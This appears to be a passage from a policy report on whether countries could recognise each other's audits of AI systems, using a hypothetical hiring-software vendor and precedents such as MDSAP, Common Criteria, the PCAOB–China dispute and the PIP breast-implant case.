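An audit treaty between these countries would start from very different legal positions. Customers in Japan or Singapore can already give a foreign audit as much weight as they want because no rule prevents it, whereas in China even a domestic audit can't replace the regulator's decision.

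### One hiring tool in five markets

This is roughly what each market would require of Larkfield and the employers who buy its software:

| Market | Compulsory outside audit | Other main duties |
|---|---|---|
| New York City | Yes, within the past year, if the employer relies on the score heavily enough | The employer posts a summary and tells candidates |
| EU, from December 2027 | No | Larkfield assesses the software, keeps technical documents, signs a declaration, adds the CE mark and registers the system |
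| Britain | No | Equality law applies, and data protection law will usually call for an impact assessment |
| Singapore | No | Employers follow fair hiring guidelines, with a new workplace fairness law due in 2027 |
| South Korea | No | If the software counts as high-impact, Larkfield must manage risks, allow human oversight and keep records |

The duties also fall on different parties. In New York the employer must get the audit, while in the EU Larkfield must do most of the work. In South Korea the company can ask the science ministry whether its software is high-impact, and the answer may depend on how closely people review the scores. The EU's AI Act requires some users of high-risk AI to assess its effects on fundamental rights, but this applies mainly to public bodies and providers of public services, so an ordinary private employer wouldn't have to.

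Auditors in all five markets would want much of the same evidence, including a description of the software, its version history, a record of its training data, a list of complaints and a stored copy of the version on sale. Larkfield's proof that recruiters can overrule a score would help in the EU and South Korea. Its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would be reasonable support in all five, though it wouldn't be enough by itself in New York or the EU.

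The bias figures are harder to reuse in other countries. New York's auditor uses American racial categories and, where possible, data from real American hiring rounds. A British customer could still be interested in the figures for women, but the figures for race would be less useful because Britain and the United States classify race differently. Data on applicants in Brooklyn also isn't good evidence about applicants in Warsaw. Under the EU Act, a system is presumed to meet one of the data requirements if the provider trained and tested it on data from the setting where people will use it.

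Some problems would appear only in local tests. Young men in South Korea and Singapore generally have to do lengthy military service. Hiring software trained on British CVs could treat that time as unemployment and mark them down, and tests on British or American applicants would probably miss the error.

Reusing evidence could save a lot of work even if no country accepted a foreign auditor's conclusions. Suppose a voluntary audit takes 40 days in each of five markets, with 30 spent on a common file of evidence and ten on local tests. Five separate audits would take 200 days. If the auditors could rely on one common file, they would need 80 days, 30 to build the file and 50 for the local tests. These figures are invented, but the saving is large whenever the common part is large. Each auditor would have to trust the people who built the file, so she would probably repeat a sample of their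 work.

### What stands in the way

#### Different things to audit

New York's bias audits, ISO/IEC 42001 audits and Illinois's audits of frontier developers cover such different things that no agreement can make one a substitute for another. Experts can still record which parts overlap, as the American standards institute NIST and Singapore's media authority did in 2023 when they mapped the AI Verify framework against NIST's framework for managing AI risk. Larkfield can check such a map for documents to reuse, but the map doesn't oblige a regulator to accept them.

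#### Criteria

Two auditors can reach opposite conclusions from the same numbers if they apply different tests. Suppose Larkfield's software advances 300 of 1,000 men and 250 of 1,000 women. The impact ratio is 0.25 ÷ 0.30, or 0.83, above the American four-fifths threshold. But a gap that large would arise by chance only about 1% of the time if the software treated men and women alike, so an auditor who tested for statistical significance would report a problem.

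When there are few applicants, a large gap in selection rates could easily be due to chance. For example, if the software picks eight of 20 men and five of 20 women, the ratio of women's to men's selection rates is only 0.63, but chance could easily explain the gap. A common standard could require auditors to report the counts, the ratio and the uncertainty together, which is technical work and not very difficult. Each country could then apply its own threshold to the same report.

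European standards may help with other criteria. They can adopt international standards whole or refer to them, and the Commission says it prefers international standards where they fit the Act. Luxembourg's standards institute, ILNAS, lists a draft framework for AI conformity assessment. The experience with ISO/IEC 42001 suggests that fit with the Act will be the main difficulty.

#### Independence

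An audit firm with no ties to Larkfield or its customers could do a bias audit in New York even if a separate department of the firm develops diagnostic AI for hospitals. The same firm could not become a notified body in the EU, because Article 31 bars notified bodies from developing any high-risk AI. The EU's rule prevents more conflicts of interest than New York's but leaves fewer experts available.

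Drafters could solve part of this problem by listing every tie that any country forbids and having auditors disclose them all on one form. An auditor with none of these ties would meet every country's rules on them. For other auditors, governments would have to decide how much independence to give up for a larger supply of auditors, which is a political choice in a field this small.

#### Liability

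If a British auditor wrongly passes software that a Korean employer uses, a rejected applicant in Seoul may struggle to find out whom to sue, and in which country. Insurance helps if the policy covers foreign claims. Article 31 of the EU AI Act requires notified bodies to carry insurance, but Illinois's audit law doesn't mention insurance.

Discipline has the same problem. California will be able to remove an auditor from its register, but the auditor could still work elsewhere. Countries could share lists of disciplined auditors fairly easily, but making one country's ban binding in another would need new laws, and probably a right of appeal for auditors who thought the first country had treated them unfairly.

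#### Secrets and security

A bias audit needs applicants' personal data, and European and Chinese laws restrict sending that data abroad. The auditor can often avoid the problem by sending her test program to whoever holds the data. Larkfield's German customer could run the program on its own computers and return only the totals. Somebody would have to check that the customer ran the right program on the right records.

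Recognizing foreign auditors works less well for frontier models. A government may regard a model's weights, or a list of its weaknesses in cyberattacks, as a matter of national security. The United States and China are each very unlikely to let an auditor answerable to the other examine them, however good the auditor's certificate is. Secure rooms and limited access reduce the danger of theft, but they don't help if a government objects to a foreigner learning what the audit finds. Governments could ask a domestic auditor to run tests that both sides had designed and then share only the conclusion, but they would have to trust each other a good deal to believe it.

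#### Values

Some disagreements would remain even if every auditor were honest, skilled and fully informed. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for jobs, and 60 of the men and 40 of the women are qualified. A tool that never makes a mistake selects exactly those people. Its impact ratio is 40 ÷ 60, or 0.67, which is below the four-fifths threshold. To select 50 of each, it would have to reject ten qualified men and select ten unqualified women.

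Whether the perfect tool is fair depends on what fairness means, and perhaps on why fewer women were qualified. If "qualified" means ten years of unbroken experience, that definition may be the source of the inequality. Statisticians can explain the trade-off to legislators, who must decide how to make it.

Discrimination law also protects different groups in different countries. Singapore's new workplace law bans discrimination on several grounds, including nationality, but still lets employers favour Singaporeans over foreigners. An employer in France that preferred French applicants to Spanish ones would normally break EU law. A tool that gave points for local citizenship could therefore pass a fairness audit in Singapore and fail one in France, even if both audits were done correctly.

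### Technical work and political agreement

| Obstacle | What experts could do | What governments would have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Object of the audit | Map overlaps and build a common evidence file | Whether to require an audit, and of what |
| Criteria | Agree on measures, test methods and report formats | Where to set the pass mark |
| Independence | Write one list of ties to disclose | Which ties disqualify an auditor |
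| Liability | Draft standard contracts and share disciplinary records | Who compensates foreign victims, and in which court |
| Secrets and security | Run tests where the data are and share totals | Which foreigners may examine sensitive models |
| Values | Show what each definition of fairness costs | Which definition to adopt, and whom to protect |

Experts could make the most progress on the common evidence file and the report format, neither of which would require a treaty. Both matter, since New York's published audits were hard to compare even within one city. Countries could also share checks on auditors' competence. Even if they disagree about pass marks, they could give their auditors the same practical test, such as finding a fault planted in a hiring tool, because the fault would be the same in Seoul and London.

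Political agreement on the most advanced models looks distant. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, has promised to keep seeking an international agreement on AI security despite American resistance, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). The EU also backs a proposal by Finland and Norway, with 20 other signatories, for an international body to monitor AI safety. Such a body might eventually give governments a neutral place to settle who may examine what, but it wouldn't by itself make one country accept another's auditors.

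### Reasons to keep national rules different

Differences between countries can be useful because governments know little about which audit rules work and can learn from each other's mistakes. If every country had copied New York's bias audit rule in 2023, employers in all of them could now avoid the audit by deciding the rule doesn't cover them. Any errors in a single global standard would also affect every country, and they would be slow to correct because so many governments would have to agree.

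There is also a democratic argument for local control. Korean voters can remove the legislators who decide what Korean employers may do with AI, but they can't remove the members of an international committee, who may include the companies it is supposed to restrain. Even the EU Act lets member states keep or pass laws on AI at work that protect workers better, so Germany could in principle demand more of Larkfield's customers than Portugal does.

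Accepting foreign audits too early is also risky, because auditors could get certified in the most lenient country and use that certificate everywhere else. Refusing foreign certificates is a crude defence, but a country that can't inspect foreign auditors has few alternatives.

These arguments are strongest for differences in pass marks and in whom to protect, and much weaker for having five different ways to record a software version or calculate a selection rate. Larkfield's larger competitors can afford that duplication more easily than Larkfield can, and applicants gain nothing from it. The EU's ban on foreign notified bodies is harder to judge. It has some value because it ensures that a European authority can inspect and punish the auditor, but it also excludes competent people when Europe doesn't seem to have many to spare.

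## How other fields made audits count across borders

Like Larkfield, makers of medical devices and security products, and companies that sell shares abroad, have long had to satisfy several governments, some of which wouldn't rely on foreign auditors. In a few fields, governments eventually agreed on terms for accepting each other's audits. An arrangement on accreditation is the closest to AI auditing, because it already applies to the bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001.

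### How accreditors recognise one another

An accreditor such as UKAS joins a multilateral recognition arrangement through peer evaluation. A team from other countries' accreditors examines its work against ISO/IEC 17011, the standard for accreditation bodies. If the accreditor passes, it signs the arrangement, whose members agree to treat each other's accreditations as equally reliable. A customer in Tokyo can then trust a certificate from a body that UKAS accredited without investigating either organization.

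Until the end of 2025, the international organisation ILAC ran the arrangement for laboratories and inspectors, and its counterpart IAF ran the one for certifiers. Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI) replaced both on January 1, 2026, according to Global ACI's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated launch unifies international accreditation organisations* (2026). It has members from 142 countries, according to UKAS's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launches as Global ACI* (2026).

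Regional groups organise many of the evaluations. Europe's group, the European co-operation for Accreditation (EA), has its own recognition agreement with 44 signatories, including Iceland, Britain and Egypt. EA (2026) scheduled 21 peer evaluations for the year and had carried out 12 by the end of June.

UKAS describes the principle as "accredited once, accepted everywhere". The Japanese accreditation group JAC (2026), in a presentation on the new system, calls this a long-term goal that also depends on each market's laws. Germany's accreditor, DAkkS (2026), says that only a reference in a country's law, or in a contract under a voluntary scheme, can lead to mutual recognition. Global ACI has therefore written a model clause for legislators and buyers, which appears in NATA's *Specifying the Use of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Accreditation* (2026). The clause specifies certificates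 from bodies whose accreditor has signed the arrangement "for the relevant standard and scope".

Some laws instead restrict which foreign audits count. Under the EU's carbon border charge, which began in January 2026, an accredited verifier must check the emissions from producing imported steel, cement and certain other goods. A verifier in India must be accredited by a body in the European Economic Area, even though India has its own accreditor. The AI Act similarly restricts foreign notified bodies.

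A legal dispute nearly split the system before it started. In September 2025, 41 European accreditors demanded changes to the new organisation's rules, some of which they thought contradicted European law, and EA raised the possibility of withdrawing (DAkkS, *41 WTO countries demand significant changes to GLOBAC documents*, 2025). Lawyers for the two sides reached a deal that November. The revised constitution gives national law precedence over Global ACI's requirements (EA, *Highlights of the 60th General Assembly*, 2026). DAkkS had made its membership conditional on such changes, and it joined in September 2026 (Global ACI, 2026). The compromise kept the Europeans in, but it also confirmed that any country can override Global ACI's requirements by passing a law.

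### Three accreditations for one AI standard

In March 2026, BSI obtained accreditation from North America's ANAB to certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, although it already had British and Dutch accreditation to do so. All three accreditors belong to the recognition system, so one accreditation would have been enough if customers everywhere treated them as interchangeable.

BSI said the American accreditation would give the US market confidence in its certificates, which suggests that some American customers prefer an accreditor they know. But BSI also advertises being the first certifier with all three accreditations, so marketing may have been part of the reason. It may have needed the Dutch accreditation for legal reasons, since EU rules generally require a certifier to use the accreditor of the country where it is established, and BSI has a Dutch company. BSI's choice is therefore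 only weak evidence that recognition isn't working. Still, a large certifier considered the extra accreditations worth paying for, and a small rival might not be able to afford them.

A more serious gap is that IAF's final list of what accreditors had agreed to recognise included no sub-scope for AI, though it had sub-scopes for information security, food safety, energy management and preventing bribery. In IAF's *Scopes*, certificates under a main scope are "equally reliable" because the certifiers follow the same general standard, such as ISO/IEC 17021-1 for management systems. Certificates under a sub-scope are "equivalent" because the certified companies also meet the same standard.

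ANAB's *International Recognition* doesn't list an AI sub-scope either, and the two sub-scopes that Global ACI recognised for EA in April 2026 covered wholesale stores and product carbon footprints. A foreign certificate for an AI management system therefore has general recognition. Peers of the accreditor behind it have checked how that accreditor oversees management-system certifiers, but they apparently haven't checked its oversight of those that audit AI as a separate scope.

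This gap may close soon. EA (2025) requires its members to use ISO/IEC 42006 when they accredit AI certifiers, and it has a working group on AI. India's accreditor uses the same standard. A sub-scope would also make the model clause more useful, because a regulator could name AI management systems and know that the signatories had agreed on what the certificate means.

Certificates for individual auditors have similar limits. TRECCERT says its accredited certificates for AI auditors carry "uninterrupted global recognition". ANAB is recognized as an accreditor of bodies that certify people, but this doesn't oblige a regulator in Seoul to grant a certificate holder any permissions. The system also doesn't cover bias audits in New York or tests of frontier models unless somebody makes them accredited activities.

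### One audit for several medical device regulators

The Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP) goes further than accreditation because its members, the regulators of Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States, agreed to use the same audits. It began as a working group in 2012, according to Bouchra's *Medical Device Single Audit Program* (2026). Citeline's *More Manufacturers Sign Up For Single Audits As MDSAP Becomes Operational* reported that a pilot ended in December 2016 and the programme became fully operational the next month.

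A manufacturer hires one auditing organisation that the participating regulators have authorised. The auditors check the manufacturer's quality management system against shared requirements and any extra ones from the countries where it sells. They write a report that all the regulators can use, so a factory that might otherwise have received five sets of inspectors can deal with one.

The regulators also agreed on who may do the audits. *Medical Device Regulatory Audit Reports*, from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), refers to one shared document on requirements for auditing organisations and another on auditors' competence and training. Regulators in Brazil and Canada apply the same rules for choosing auditors, so neither has to rely on the other's.

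In 2025 the programme covered 7,357 facilities, 4.2% more than the year before, according to Levy, Pilgrim and Loh (2026), in *MDSAP Updates and Possible Requirement in Brazil*. Participation is compulsory only for certain devices sold in Canada, though Brazil might require it of foreign manufacturers. The number of facilities is good evidence that the programme can operate on a large scale, but weaker evidence that manufacturers like it, since many may have joined to keep their Canadian customers. It also doesn't show whether the audits are as thorough as the inspections they replaced.

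Regulators have been more cautious about using the audits to decide whether a new device may go on sale. McCarty (2025), in *Little interest shown in premarket use of MDSAP audits*, reported that regulators had signed on mainly for devices already on the market. An audit of a factory's procedures doesn't show that a pacemaker works, and each country still decides for itself whether to allow a new device on sale.

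Britain and South Korea want to join the programme's governing council, according to MedTech Europe's *Call to manufacturers* (2026). MedTech Europe also asks companies to let European regulators watch audits that combine the programme's requirements with the EU's. This is a sensible way to build trust, because the regulators can judge the auditors' work before they have to rely on it.

### Security certificates with a ceiling

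The Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement covers the security of IT products, such as operating systems and network equipment. A laboratory evaluates the product, a national scheme issues a certificate, and the other members accept it. Some members issue certificates, while others only accept them, as Common Criteria India's *International Partners* explains. Cyprus joined as an accepting member in August 2025. A small country can therefore use foreign evaluations without running its own laboratories.

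The Common Criteria have seven evaluation assurance levels, which describe how thoroughly evaluators examined a product rather than how secure it is. The original arrangement, from May 2000, recognised certificates up to level 4. Members replaced it in September 2014, according to *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, a page from Germany's federal cybersecurity agency.

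Under the 2014 terms, recognition normally stops at level 2. It can extend to level 4 if the evaluation follows a collaborative protection profile, a set of security requirements and tests that experts from several countries have written for one type of product. If a product has a higher level but no such profile, members should treat the certificate as if it were for a lower level, according to Common Criteria's *Certified Products*. The extra evaluation work may still be valuable, but other countries don't have to recognize it.

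The ceiling probably exists because deeper evaluations depend more on the evaluators' judgement. At level 4, evaluators examine part of the product's source code, and two skilled teams could reasonably look for different weaknesses. A joint profile reduces that freedom by specifying what both teams should test. Governments also have more reason to want their own experts to evaluate products that protect state secrets.

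Countries that trust each other can still agree on more. The EU has its own certification scheme based on the Common Criteria, and atsec's *Common Criteria Certificates* lists a security product that received a level 4 certificate under it in November 2026. But applying one set of rules has been difficult. EA held a workshop in April 2026 because national accreditors had several problems with the scheme, especially with how to accredit the laboratories.

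### The dispute over Chinese audit papers

Financial auditing has had international standards for decades, and China's standards are largely based on them. Even so, the United States and China spent more than ten years arguing over who could inspect Chinese auditors.

American law requires the PCAOB, the accounting overseer created after Enron, to inspect the auditors of companies that sell shares in the United States, wherever those auditors work. The board inspects firms in more than 50 jurisdictions, according to PCAOB's *China Agreement*, but China blocked full access to firms on the mainland and in Hong Kong. Investors received audit reports from these firms, but American inspectors could not fully check the work behind them.

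In 2020 Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act. If a country blocked inspections for three years in a row, companies that used the affected auditors would lose the right to trade their shares in the United States. Congress later shortened the period to two years. In December 2021 the PCAOB formally found that it couldn't fully inspect Chinese audit firms, which put hundreds of companies at risk of a trading ban.

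In August 2022 the two countries agreed that the PCAOB could choose which firms and audits to inspect without consulting the Chinese government, see complete working papers, and interview everyone involved. PCAOB inspectors tested these promises from September to November at KPMG's firm in mainland China and PwC's in Hong Kong, TMTPost reported. On December 15 the board withdrew its 2021 finding. Its chair, Erica Williams, said the access was "only possible because of the leverage Congress created", according to Compliance Week's *PCAOB announces ‘complete access’ to audit papers of Chinese firms*.

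The agreement has led to penalties. The board published its first inspection reports on Chinese firms in May 2023 and fined three firms and four individuals a total of $7.9 million that November, according to PCAOB's *All International Updates*. In July 2025 it permanently barred a Hong Kong firm over its audits of Luckin Coffee and two other companies, Bloomberg Tax reported in *US Audit Board Chair Presses China Inspection Access on Last Day* (2025).

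American officials still doubt whether China is fully complying. In February 2026 Paul Atkins, chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, told senators that new PCAOB members would examine whether the board had "robust access" (Roland, 2026, *US SEC's Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance*). The board can reverse its finding at any time. Auditors can avoid oversight by passing work to firms outside the system. In December 2025 the PCAOB punished an American firm for violations that included failing to supervise an unregistered firm in China, according to a PCAOB announcement.

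Inspections appear to improve audits as well as punish bad ones. Phillip Lamoreaux's *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016) found that foreign auditors were more willing to report clients' problems if the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, could inspect those auditors.

### Breast implants and the certifier's liability

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants around the world for almost two decades. By 2010 investigators had discovered that it was using cheap industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had certified that PIP met European safety rules, and every EU member state accepted the certificate.

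PIP went bankrupt and couldn't compensate the women whose implants leaked, as AP reported, so many of them sued the certifier. TÜV said its job was to inspect the manufacturing process and not the implants, according to Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015). French courts took more than ten years to settle what a certifier owed the women:

- **2013:** a lower court found TÜV liable.
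- **July 2015:** an appeals court cleared it, which meant that about 1,700 women would have to repay their compensation.
- **October 2018:** France's highest court threw out the 2015 ruling and held that TÜV's duties included checking the implants, according to Reuters.
- **February 2021:** the appeals court in Aix-en-Provence, which had also issued the 2015 ruling, ordered TÜV to pay €3,000 each to more than 13,000 women, as DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) reported.
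- **May 2023:** the highest court issued four decisions after appeals courts had reached very different results, according to TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023).
- **January and June 2024:** the highest court held that the certifier could be liable because it should have made unannounced inspections, or inspections prompted by the circumstances, according to Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*.

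According to the 2021 ruling, TÜV should have noticed that PIP had bought far too little gel from its only authorised supplier for the number of implants it made. In an invented example, 100,000 implants that each hold 300 grams need 30 tonnes of gel. If the invoices show only ten tonnes, the rest must have come from somewhere else. This check requires only two records and some multiplication, although TÜV had called the fraud "undetectable" (Medical Xpress, 2018).

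The case also shows a drawback of recognition. Every EU country had accepted one certifier's judgement, so a mistake made in Germany applied in all of them. A separate French lawsuit involved 20,000 victims in 14 countries, according to Medical Brief's *German agency must pay up for faulty breast implants*. If each country had required its own check, one of them might have found the industrial silicone earlier, but manufacturers of good implants would have paid for a lot of duplicate work.

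### What the arrangements have in common

| Arrangement | Shared criteria | Who checks the auditors | Main limit on recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global ACI | Standards for accreditors and certifiers | National accreditors, which evaluate one another | Laws and customers can ignore it |
| MDSAP | Common rules on quality systems, plus national additions | The participating regulators | Doesn't replace approval of the device |
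| Common Criteria | Common methods and levels for evaluating security | National certification schemes | Level 2, or level 4 with a joint profile |
| American oversight of foreign auditors | American auditing rules | PCAOB inspectors | Applies only to work for companies that sell shares in the United States |
| EU notified bodies at the time of PIP | EU law on medical devices | The authority in the certifier's own country | None within the EU |

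Every arrangement had shared criteria, but the Chinese dispute and the PIP scandal show that these aren't enough. Somebody outside the auditor's firm has to be able to check its work, and a foreign government may insist on doing so itself. The arrangements between countries with very different legal systems also kept recognition narrow. Liability is the least settled condition. PIP's victims could sue a certifier that had money, but the rules on what it owed them emerged only after they had been harmed.

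These cases are famous for having succeeded or failed, while negotiations that collapsed early leave few records, so nobody can use the cases to estimate how often such agreements work. For every PIP, there may be thousands of notified-body certificates that were sound. The arrangements also differ in many ways at once. MDSAP had a narrow subject, willing regulators and a compulsory Canadian market, and we can't tell from its history which of these mattered most. A single case can still disprove a general claim, such as the claim that countries with similar auditing standards will accept each other's auditors.

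### Would the same conditions work for AI?

Audits of AI management systems are the best candidates for a programme like MDSAP because shared criteria exist for them. Larkfield's auditors could check the company against ISO/IEC 42001 and add a short list of questions for each market, such as whether Korean recruiters can overrule a score. Regulators would have to authorise the auditors jointly, and legislators would have to let the regulators use the reports. Several countries on Larkfield's list don't require an outside audit, so the programme might have to begin with voluntary audits, which would give companies less reason to join.

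Criteria for AI models are much less settled, and the models change quickly. Apple released iOS 26 in September 2025, but atsec lists its Common Criteria certificate for the iPhone under December 3, 2026. That delay may be tolerable for an operating system that changes gradually. If Larkfield released a new version of its software every month, a certificate that took six months would describe a product six versions old. Some AI systems also continue to learn after release, which changes their behaviour during use, as the OECD notes in its summary of ISO/IEC 42001.

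Countries could deal with this by recognising a test method and the laboratories that use it, instead of a certificate for one version. Larkfield would have an approved laboratory rerun the same tests after each significant update, and foreign regulators would accept the latest result. This would suit bias tests, which are quick to repeat. It would work less well for tests of dangerous abilities, because evaluators often have to invent new methods for a new model.

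Outsiders could fairly easily inspect auditors of ordinary business software. Like the PCAOB, a foreign inspector could pick some finished audits, read the working papers and question the staff. Applicants' names could be removed from the papers first. Inspecting auditors of frontier models would be harder. China resisted inspections of company accounts for more than a decade, and a list of ways to make a model help with cyberattacks is far more sensitive than most accounts. Illinois's law could also leave inspectors with little to read, because it lets developers stop auditors from copying documents.

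Inspectors from several countries could partly solve this problem without seeing the developer's files, by watching the auditor test a practice model that contained planted faults and no secrets. They would learn whether she was competent, but not whether she had reported honestly on the real model. To check that, governments might have to rely on inspectors from the developer's own country, an arrangement the United States refused with China.

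The American threat also worked because Chinese companies wanted access to American investors. The EU has some similar power over AI developers because the Commission can restrict a general-purpose model's access to a market of 27 countries. A small country that made the same threat might lose the product.

Limits on scope are probably the easiest condition to copy. Governments could start by accepting foreign audits of AI management systems and standard bias calculations, and leave audits of the most dangerous abilities to national evaluators. Close allies could agree on more, as EU countries have for IT security. Countries could also use the assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues propose for frontier AI, and accept foreign audits only at the lowest level. But recognition would then stop where qualified auditors are scarcest and duplicate audits waste the most expertise.

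Large AI developers are better able than PIP was to pay for the harm they cause. Larkfield might not be, so a recognition agreement could require its auditor to carry insurance for foreign claims, and could specify which country's courts would hear them. It should also require the parties to keep a copy of the audited version, so that an auditor can't simply blame a later update for a fault.

The agreement could also define the warning signs that an auditor must follow up. The equivalent of PIP's gel invoices might be a developer's bills for computing power. If the bills showed far more training than the developer had declared, the auditor would have to ask what the rest was for.
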